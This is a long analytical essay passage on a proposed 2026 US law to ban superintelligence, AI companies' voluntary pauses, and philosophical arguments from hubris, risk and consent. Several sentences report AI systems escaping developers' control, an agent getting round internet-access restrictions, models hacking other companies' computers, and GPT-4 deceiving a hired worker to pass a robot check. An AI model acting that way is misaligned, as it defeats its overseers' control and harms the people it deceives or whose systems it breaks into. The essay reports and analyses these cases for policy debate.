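The 2025 statement and the draft treaty had no legal force. On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence under American law, co-sponsored by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. In the weeks before, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that AI systems had escaped their control and hacked into other companies' computers, and Sanders' office presented the bill as a response in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

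### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would bar anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, and a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed. The ban would be permanent, though a later Congress could repeal it. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a prohibition that would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public agreed to go ahead, but the bill sets no condition for lifting the ban.

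The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

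Because the pause has no fixed end, its length would depend on the president, who nominates cabinet secretaries and directs their departments. A president who disliked limits on AI could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who wanted a longer halt could leave posts empty. Bostrom had worried that whoever approves a launch can always find a reason to wait, but under this bill approval too early seems just as likely.

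The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke the law, whether they ran a company or acted alone, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would permanently dissolve them. They could also lose the assets and intellectual property involved.

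A foreign policy clause would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, cooperation with allies and measures such as export controls. American companies would have to stop without waiting for any of these, although Scher and colleagues had estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

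Sanders compared the task to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to destroy the same classes of missile under mutual inspection. That is a good precedent for an agreement with China, but it does not support stopping before China does. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a closer precedent for stopping first, and he was able to do it because his generals hardly wanted the weapons.

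### Whether the ban would cover existing models

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary that accompanied the announcement, used a much lower standard than their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

| Wording | How good the system is | At what |
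|---|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance, or someone could easily modify it to do so | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance | Most domains |
| Bill text, as Stan reports it | Beats human performance | Most domains or tasks |

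Under the wording of 3 September, existing models probably qualified as superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. AGI usually means a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so if Brockman was right and the summary had been law, Astra would have been an illegal superintelligence. The clause about modification covers even more models, because developers can often add abilities to a finished model with a little more training or better tools.

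"Exceeds" and "most domains" are much stricter, but neither the summary nor the release specifies which humans the system must exceed. A good language model in 2026 can answer more questions about law, medicine and chemistry than a typical adult, so it might exceed that person in most testable subjects. It probably does not exceed the best specialists across most of their work. The 2025 statement avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform all humans. A court applying the bill would have to choose a standard, and that choice might decide whether the leading companies were already breaking the law.

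In each version, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity. In the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later release sensibly drops "undermining", since a chatbot that spreads rumours could arguably undermine a government. Nobody can safely test for either ability, so Scher and colleagues counted calculations instead.

The part of the bill most likely to apply to existing models is a separate list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026). The article quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include getting round restrictions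 to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their release of 23 September that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already had. Depending on how a court read it, the clause on deception might cover even GPT-4, which in a 2023 test told a worker hired online that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots.

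Tom's Guide said that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is probably true, because many small models can't do anything on the list to a worrying degree. But the sponsors may well have meant to reach the most capable models already in use. Casar said that the bill would immediately halt dangerous abilities, such as AI developing new AI in place of people, which implies that somebody is already doing this.

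The ban on possession would be the hardest to enforce. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, presented a model called Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone can download and modify it. If a court found one of the six characteristics in such a model, everyone with a copy would possess an illegal system. The government could not recall the copies, just as scientists could not withdraw the 1918 flu genome.

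### Where the threshold falls

The pause's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations gives developers a clearer rule, because they can estimate the number before they start training. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many for GPT-4, which it finished training in 2022, so the bill would treat a four-year-old model as advanced. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 reporting order and ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

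Like the treaty's ceiling, this threshold would become less effective as methods improved. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues used, a developer could use 10²⁵ calculations two years into the pause to build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. The list of characteristics might cover such a model, but only after somebody had trained it, since developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities. A developer who stayed under the threshold could therefore commit a crime by accident, and a jury would have to decide whether training the model had been reckless.

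Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. Requiring approval keeps the decision with elected politicians but makes it slow, and a threshold that is ten times too high after two years needs frequent revision.

### Britain and Bloomington

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that Britain also had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The British government's update on AI policy a day earlier had listed no bill on the most advanced systems, and British bills without government support rarely become law. On 21 November, campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

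In November, before either national legislature had acted, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed an ordinance against artificial general intelligence, which it defined as technology "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and able to improve itself. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, had introduced a harsher version in October. The council removed possible fines for people who use such systems, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, and Rollo said he had only meant to target developers. The council also dropped a clause that required 95 percent of eligible voters to agree to a repeal. Only about two thirds of eligible Americans vote even in a presidential election, so the clause would have made repeal by vote practically impossible.

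Rollo admits that the city cannot currently enforce the ordinance, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when anyone will reach it. He said that a fine of $2,500 a day would make no difference to OpenAI. He hopes that hundreds of cities will pass similar laws and force state and national lawmakers to take the question seriously. He also thinks that residents might use the ordinance to seek a court order against an AI company that harmed them.

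Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, admires Rollo but called the ordinance pointless. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", because nobody would know which drugs it covered. He thought the city should deal with what it controls, such as street cameras and the software it buys.

Cate is right about the ordinance by itself, but Rollo's hope has some support. Brown and Duguid had argued that local protest and regulation slowed nuclear power without any general agreement, and by 2026 many American towns were doing the same to data centres. In a speech in December, Sanders said that voters in 46 out of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit the construction of new data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. A town can do this because a data centre needs land and a building permit, but a company can train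 a model in another state without needing anything from Bloomington. The votes on data centres are also poor evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. Many Americans worry about the environmental effects of AI, as the Los Angeles Times noted, and would probably vote the same way even if they had never heard that AI might cause extinction.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In 2023 the heads of the leading companies ignored the letter asking for a pause, but by 2026 several of them were asking for something similar. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it,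 the news agency ANI reported.

Both companies had already stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards.

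On 3 September Sanders's office complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all pledged to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. That was no longer quite fair to OpenAI or Anthropic, where work had stopped in August. The complaint about pledges was better founded. In February Anthropic had abandoned its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor.

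The pauses show that a company can stop for a while without going bankrupt or losing its place among the leaders, which many people had doubted. But they were short, followed accidents, and ended when the company itself was satisfied.

On 30 November Amodei went further, writing that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. He called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which drew immediate criticism from the industry, Phillips reports. The six-week minimum is less than a quarter of the six months that signatories of the 2023 letter requested.

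According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, judged on 5 November that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that is right, a six-week delay now postpones as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before. A developer that pauses alone would also lose twice as much ground to a competitor that carries on, just when the people doing the research most want more time.

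This may be why company leaders usually attach a condition to their support for a pause. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In Grace's model of an arms race, a player who thinks the danger is high enough and copies the other side behaves this way. Such players can all want to stop and still never do it, because each waits to be sure that the others will. A law that bound all the companies in a country would remove this problem within that country.

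On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman also called for common rules, with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold of ability, and shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

Such limits would rise as safety methods improved, so OpenAI would still build superintelligence, but more slowly. Under the Sanders bill, superintelligence would remain illegal whatever the evidence, unless Congress passed a new act. Pacing is the better policy if researchers can recognise when their safeguards are good enough. If they can't, each limit will probably rise when the companies become impatient, and nobody will know which increase went too far. The November proposals do not settle who would judge the safeguards, but the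 Sanders bill would give that job to its new department for systems below superintelligence.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a more alarming but less specific warning in a post on 22 November. He wrote that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a machine "1,000 times smarter" than humans in every field. He wanted the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, although he heads a division called Superintelligence Labs. Altman had started from the same assumption when he proposed what became OpenAI in 2015.

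Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but noted that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down, or even said that the government should step in. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international deal with China.

Some of the companies' employees went further than their leaders and endorsed the Sanders bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and that nobody should gamble on it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

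### The opponents

President Trump rejected both the ban and the slowdown. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That week he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States was far ahead of China. He ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If the government used that term for all AI, a law against superintelligence would be confusing.

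Trump's argument about the race is the one Drexler made in 1986, and it is strongest against an American ban without a Chinese one. Casar acknowledged that even some people in the industry who favoured a pause objected to a compulsory domestic one without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't address competition from China. The race argument also assumes that the winner could control what it had built, which Sanders and Casar doubt.

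The administration preferred voluntary measures. Trump signed an order in June creating a process for companies to share new models with the government before release, and in September he announced an AI Force and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. The channel could help during an accident, but it does not bar either country from building anything.

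Others besides Trump were sceptical. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach". His group wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Common Dreams reported that Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the real danger was the people who control the software. If she is right, the ban would prohibit something nobody can build, but the rules on less powerful systems might still help by restraining the companies she worries about.

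### After the midterm elections

The bill was still in committee on 6 November, and Republicans controlled that Congress. After the elections Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On the Senate floor on 2 December he described AI as a national emergency. He conceded that the leading experts' fears might be misplaced, but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of each Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

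A new majority would make hearings and votes easier to get, but it could not enact the ban by itself. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. There are some signs that such an alliance is possible. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, and that month ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight.

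Casar seems to have acted on these numbers. On 11 November he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Such a bill would come close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and cover the activity that Amodei wants to slow by law. Its drafters would first have to decide how much of the research AI may do before the law applies. According to Schlangen, the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

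## Hubris, risk or consent: what the case for giving up a technology rests on

The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence with no condition for lifting the ban. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public agreed to have it. Anyone who prefers the permanent ban needs a reason to forbid even a safe superintelligence, or to think that nobody could ever show one to be safe.

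Critics of new technologies often accuse engineers of hubris, by which they can mean two things. The first is that engineers overestimate their own skill. This is a claim about risk, and a long record of machines that worked as intended would be evidence against it. The second is that engineers overstep a limit that people should respect however skilful they are, and no record of success could refute that.

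One way to tell which charge a critic is making is to ask whether the objection would disappear if everyone knew the technology was safe. "Safe" here has to mean only that the technology does what its makers intend and injures nobody. If it meant having no bad effects of any kind, including on equality or family life, nearly every objection would disappear.

### Joy's appeals to humility

By this test, most of Joy's language about arrogance concerns risk. His claim that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities" drew on his own struggles to make software reliable. He used the phrase "Faustian bargain", which suggests forbidden knowledge, to introduce the danger that nanotechnology might destroy the biosphere. He also quoted Freeman Dyson on the "technical arrogance" of the physicists who built nuclear weapons. Dyson meant an illusion of unlimited power, which is also a mistake about one's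 own abilities.

The passage about his grandmother is harder to classify. She worked as a nurse for almost 70 years and disapproved of taking antibiotics unless they were absolutely necessary. Joy credited her with respect for "the order of life", and thought this brought a humility that "we, with our early-21st-century chutzpah, lack at our peril". An order of life sounds like a limit that skill cannot remove, but "at our peril" is a warning about consequences. Joy also wrote that the commonsense view is "often right, in advance of the scientific evidence", so he seems to have valued this respect mainly as a way to notice dangers before scientists can prove them. He thought she would find it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making simple things work and managing themselves.

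Joy's grandmother was right to oppose the overuse of antibiotics, as the spread of resistant bacteria has shown, but her instinct to respect the order of life is less reliable as a general rule. Joy mentions that his grandfather, a diabetic, benefited greatly from improved treatments. For much of the twentieth century, these included insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and using it interfered with that order.

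A few of Joy's objections would hold even if the technologies were proved safe. He feared that people might use genetic engineering to divide themselves into "several separate and unequal species", which would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy depends. He also doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human, and that near-immortality was the best utopia to aim for. He preferred a utopia founded on altruism, an idea he took from the French writer Jacques Attali, and cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness.

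These are good reasons to want less from technology, but Joy did not use them alone to justify relinquishment. He asked whether people needed to take "such a high risk of total destruction" to gain yet more knowledge and more things. His doubts about happiness strengthen the argument from risk, because a smaller risk is enough to outweigh small gains. If genetics, nanotechnology and robotics all turned out to be safe, his essay would still contain a case for equality and simpler wants, but hardly any case for giving up those technologies.

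### Objections that would survive proof of safety

Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to remake human nature, tried to make a case that did not depend on danger. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report on drugs and genetic techniques that people might use to improve themselves rather than to cure disease. The council wrote that the bigger ethical issues "have little to do with safety". It listed safety among the "familiar sources of concern", along with unfairness, unequal access and threats to freedom, and put "Hubris or humility" in a separate group of "essential" concerns.

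The members were impatient with people who worried mainly that the poor would not get the new techniques, and compared them to a diner who complains that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small. The comparison assumes that the techniques are harmful, which supporters of enhancement deny.

The Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel made the argument most carefully. His essay grew out of a paper he had written for the council, according to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, took the usual objections one at a time and asked what would be left without them:

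- Cloning is unsafe, but he supposed that clones might one day face no greater risk than other children.
- A cloned child does not choose its genes, but neither does any other child. Nor can a concern for children's freedom explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.
- Genetically improved athletes would have an advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes than others.
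- If everyone paid to make their children taller, nobody would gain, and families who could not pay would be worse off. A government could deal with this by subsidising the treatment for the poor and taxing those who bought it.
- Choosing a child's sex can be a form of discrimination against girls. A clinic in Virginia had an answer to that. It sorted sperm before conception, using the fact that sperm that produce girls carry more DNA, and accepted only couples who wanted a child of the sex they had fewer of. Most of them had chosen girls.

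Sandel thought the remaining problem was the "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit ourselves. He argued that parents who design a child forget that its talents are a gift, and he quoted the theologian William F. May, who said that parenthood teaches "openness to the unbidden". Sandel saw healing a sick child as different because it lets the child's natural abilities flourish.

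Hubris in this sense means breaching a limit, so the argument has to explain why the limit matters. Sandel gave a religious explanation, that people who think their talents are wholly their own doing confuse their role with God's. He also gave a secular one. If people could choose their genes, others could blame them for choosing badly, and a basketball coach might reproach a player for being too short. Successful people would also feel less obliged to share, because they would think they had earned their talents. He compared this sharing to insurance, which works because people do not know who will fall ill. If genetic tests could tell them, the healthy would stop buying insurance and everyone else would pay far more.

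The secular explanation is a set of predictions about how people would behave, so evidence could count against it. If enhanced people turned out to be as generous as everybody else, much of it would fail. Sandel's objection could therefore hold even if enhancement injured no individual, but most of the secular version requires that it harm society. Someone could still hold that the drive to mastery is a bad trait whatever its consequences, and Sandel seems to think so.

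The arguments of Sandel and the council may persuade a person to decline a technology, but they give a government little reason to forbid it to everyone. Sandel saw the same hubris in parents who push their children through tutoring and sports training, and hardly anyone wants to outlaw tutoring. The council wrote that it was not condemning biotechnological power.

### The reversal test

Transhumanists suspected that many of these objections came from mere attachment to the way things are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher, called this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cited a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper,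 less reliable service that the others had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one.

Their test applies to anything that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan. If someone thinks that raising it would be bad overall, the test is to consider whether lowering it would be good. A person who thinks that both would be bad has to explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby, because few levels are. If *V*(*x*) is how good things are at level *x*, a small change *h* alters it by about *V*′(*x*) × *h*. Unless the slope *V*′(*x*) is zero, either a small rise or a small fall must be an improvement, so both can be bad only at a peak.

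Some people can explain why something should stay as it is. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the heart to the size of the body, so its present size may be the best one. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because changing them would cost too much. But Bostrom and Ord thought no such answer worked for intelligence, partly because evolution tuned it when food was scarce and a bigger brain used more of it.

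They added a second version, the double reversal test, for people who point to the costs or risks of change:

1. Suppose that a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and that nobody can remove it.
2. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up the loss. Nearly everyone would accept it.
3. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start.
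4. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this.
5. People who accept this outcome should also accept the therapy in a world that never had the poison, since the result is the same.

The simpler test works well against the President's Council, whose members saw possible problems with much longer lives but would not have wanted shorter ones. They had raised the question themselves and then dropped it. Bostrom and Ord granted that Sandel "may pass" because he seems to want parents to control their children less than they already do.

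Sandel could probably accept the story of the poisoned water too. He could count the therapy as healing because it makes up for an injury, and nobody designed the later gain in intelligence. Bostrom and Ord compare only consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong whatever the result. Clarke (2016) also argued that they had overlooked one way of answering the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

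The test does little to weaken the case against superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord noted that it is less conclusive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be one. Someone who wants to keep the existing AI models and stop there can also answer that the models are useful and that going much further might kill everyone. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. So a defender of the ban can pass the test, but only by relying on an estimate of the risk.

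### Consent as a separate ground

The bioconservatives who did want a worldwide ban also cared about who was entitled to decide. After a conference at Boston University in September 2001, three scholars of health law published a draft treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would oblige countries to outlaw attempts to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberately altered genes. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) wrote that virtually every scientist with an opinion thought cloning people too dangerous to attempt, and they feared that a new human species would lead to slavery or genocide. But they had a further objection: "No individual scientist or corporation has the moral warrant to redesign humans". In their view, only a body that represented everyone on the planet could make such a decision, and the United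 Nations was the only candidate.

The objection that people have not consented to a technology would still apply if the technology were proven safe, but not if people agreed to it. It does not depend on a fixed limit on what people may do, and Annas and colleagues allowed that cloning might one day save humanity if a catastrophe made everybody sterile.

Others had seen it as an advantage that general agreement was not needed. Sandel quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who noted in the late 1960s that the old eugenics would have needed a large part of the population to cooperate for generations, while the new genetics could proceed person by person. The philosopher Robert Nozick liked the idea of a "genetic supermarket" for parents because nobody would decide centrally what future people should be like. For both, the consent that mattered was that of the people using the technique.

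That is enough if the effects stay with the users. The President's Council on Bioethics pointed out that they often don't. If most children take drugs to improve their memory, parents who refuse may look neglectful, and a football player who doesn't take steroids may get hurt by opponents who do. These pressures are real but fairly mild, and societies put up with many like them. A technology that could kill everyone is a much clearer case, because people who never chose it bear the same risk as those who did.

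The first atomic test shows how consent differs from risk. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By Joy's account, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Edward Teller, who had raised the problem, later dismissed the danger entirely. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to an expected 7,000 deaths or so. Someone could agree that the physicists judged the risk correctly and that it was worth taking in wartime, and still think that a few people in a secret project had no right to accept it for everybody else.

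Consent on this scale is very hard to get. On 6 November 2003 the legal committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to suspend talks on a French and German proposal for a treaty against cloning people. Another 15 countries abstained and 17 were absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The nonbinding text that the committee approved in February 2005 appeals to "human dignity", and a diplomat told McCook that it was ambiguous on purpose (*UN bans reproductive cloning*).

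A body like this would approve neither cloning nor a ban on it, so the result depends on who has to persuade the others. Annas and colleagues understood this, and wanted to outlaw the work first so that its supporters would have to get the law changed. They took the idea from the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to do something dangerous. That is sensible for mistakes that nobody can undo, but as a general rule it would stop almost everything, since inventors did not ask the world's permission for the telephone or the contraceptive pill.

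### The grounds for prohibiting superintelligence

The two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement correspond to risk and consent. The ban would continue until both scientists and the public were satisfied, so public opposition alone could keep it in place, as could scientists' doubts, even if the public was ready to gamble. Once both were satisfied, the statement would give no further reason for a ban. Yoshua Bengio raised both concerns in his comment. He wanted researchers to find out how to design AI that cannot harm people, and he wanted the public to have a much stronger say.

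Other signatories gave reasons of their own, which Hardin collected, and not all of them fit the statement so neatly.

| Signatory | Reason | If superintelligence were proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Beall, former Pentagon official | Without safeguards, it could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris" | The objection lapses |
| Walter Kim, evangelical leader | People should not rush to build machines "we cannot control" | It mostly lapses |
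| Stephen Fry, actor | It would be a power we could "neither understand nor control" | It lapses, but he thinks this impossible by definition |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | It is "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and unnecessary | Part of it may remain |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | It threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity" | It probably remains |
| Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | Nobody building it has asked humanity | It remains until somebody asks |

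Beall is the only one of these to use the word hubris, and he means a lack of safeguards. The religious leaders also talked mostly about control. Neither Moore nor Kim, in their comments, used the religious argument that Sandel describes, that such a project confuses our role with God's. Both were enthusiastic about other AI, with Moore wanting people to develop powerful tools rapidly to cure diseases and Kim wanting them to use the technology to relieve suffering. Moore did call superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous, but he gave no separate reason for calling it immoral, and if he meant that it is immoral because it is dangerous, the word adds nothing to the argument from risk.

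Moore, Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all added that superintelligence was unnecessary, because controllable tools could do what people need. This resembles Joy's view that our material needs are limited, and it strengthens the argument from risk in the same way. But if only a superintelligence could end ageing, many people would not call it unnecessary.

These reasons are not enough to justify a permanent ban. Sanders defended his bill by saying that he would rather be safe than sorry, but that would not justify keeping the ban if the risk went away. Fry's claim would, but it does not follow from defining a superintelligence as a system that outperforms people. A chess program outperforms every human player, and its owner can still switch it off. Nobody knows whether people could control a system with much wider abilities as easily. A more careful claim would be that no test could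 prove such a system safe before people relied on it. That may be true of present methods, but it is a strong claim about all future ones.

Someone could also object to a superintelligence that worked perfectly. If it did everything better than people, they might hand over one decision after another until nothing depended on them. Robinson's comment suggests this objection, as does Prince Harry's that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Kaczynski's passage about humans reduced to domestic animals describes an unpleasant version of this outcome. The objection might hold even if people voted for superintelligence, because they could freely choose a comfortable dependence. It is the best candidate for an objection that rests on neither risk nor consent. Its supporters would have to explain why people who want such a life should not have it, and why the law should forbid the machine instead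 of limiting what people may hand over to it.

The simplest defence of making the bill permanent is that it puts the burden of proof on supporters of superintelligence, who would have to convince a later Congress to change the law. Legislators can vote for such a law without believing that superintelligence can never be made safe. If this is the sponsors' reasoning, they are closer to the signatories of the statement than the word "permanent" suggests. But they have not said what evidence should change a later Congress's mind.

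### Whether forbidding is presumptuous

Some opponents of relinquishment think the presumptuous people are those who want to forbid knowledge to everyone. Max More resented Joy's remark that advocates of new technologies lacked humility, because Joy had compared himself to Einstein. In his essay for the Extropy Institute, More placed Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. He thought the stories of Eden, Babel and Icarus also taught people to fear knowledge. He was not embarrassed by the drive to mastery, and wanted people to use technology to "debug human nature".

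The charge has more force when it is about ignorance. Whoever forbids a technology decides on behalf of sick people it might have cured, without knowing how it would have turned out. One reply is that builders also decide for everyone without knowing, and that their mistake could be final, while a later government can repeal a mistaken ban. This reply works well for humanity as a whole but less well for individuals, because repeal would not bring back those who died waiting for a cure.

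Advocates of a ban can also say that nobody knows enough, without claiming to know more than the builders. But people who know that little can't be sure what they would lose by stopping, either. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained relatives of a few million years ago, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humour or most of what their descendants would value. The example illustrates unknown benefits well, but *Australopithecus* is extinct, which may trouble readers worried about being replaced.

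How presumptuous a ban is depends a good deal on who imposes it. A law that elected representatives pass, and can repeal, is no more presumptuous than other laws, at least within that country. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is harder to defend, because the American and Chinese governments would decide for everyone else and members could bomb a data centre in a country that refused to comply. Aguirre complained that the companies had never asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable, and added, "We did". He apparently meant the poll that his institute released with the statement, but it covered only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's people.
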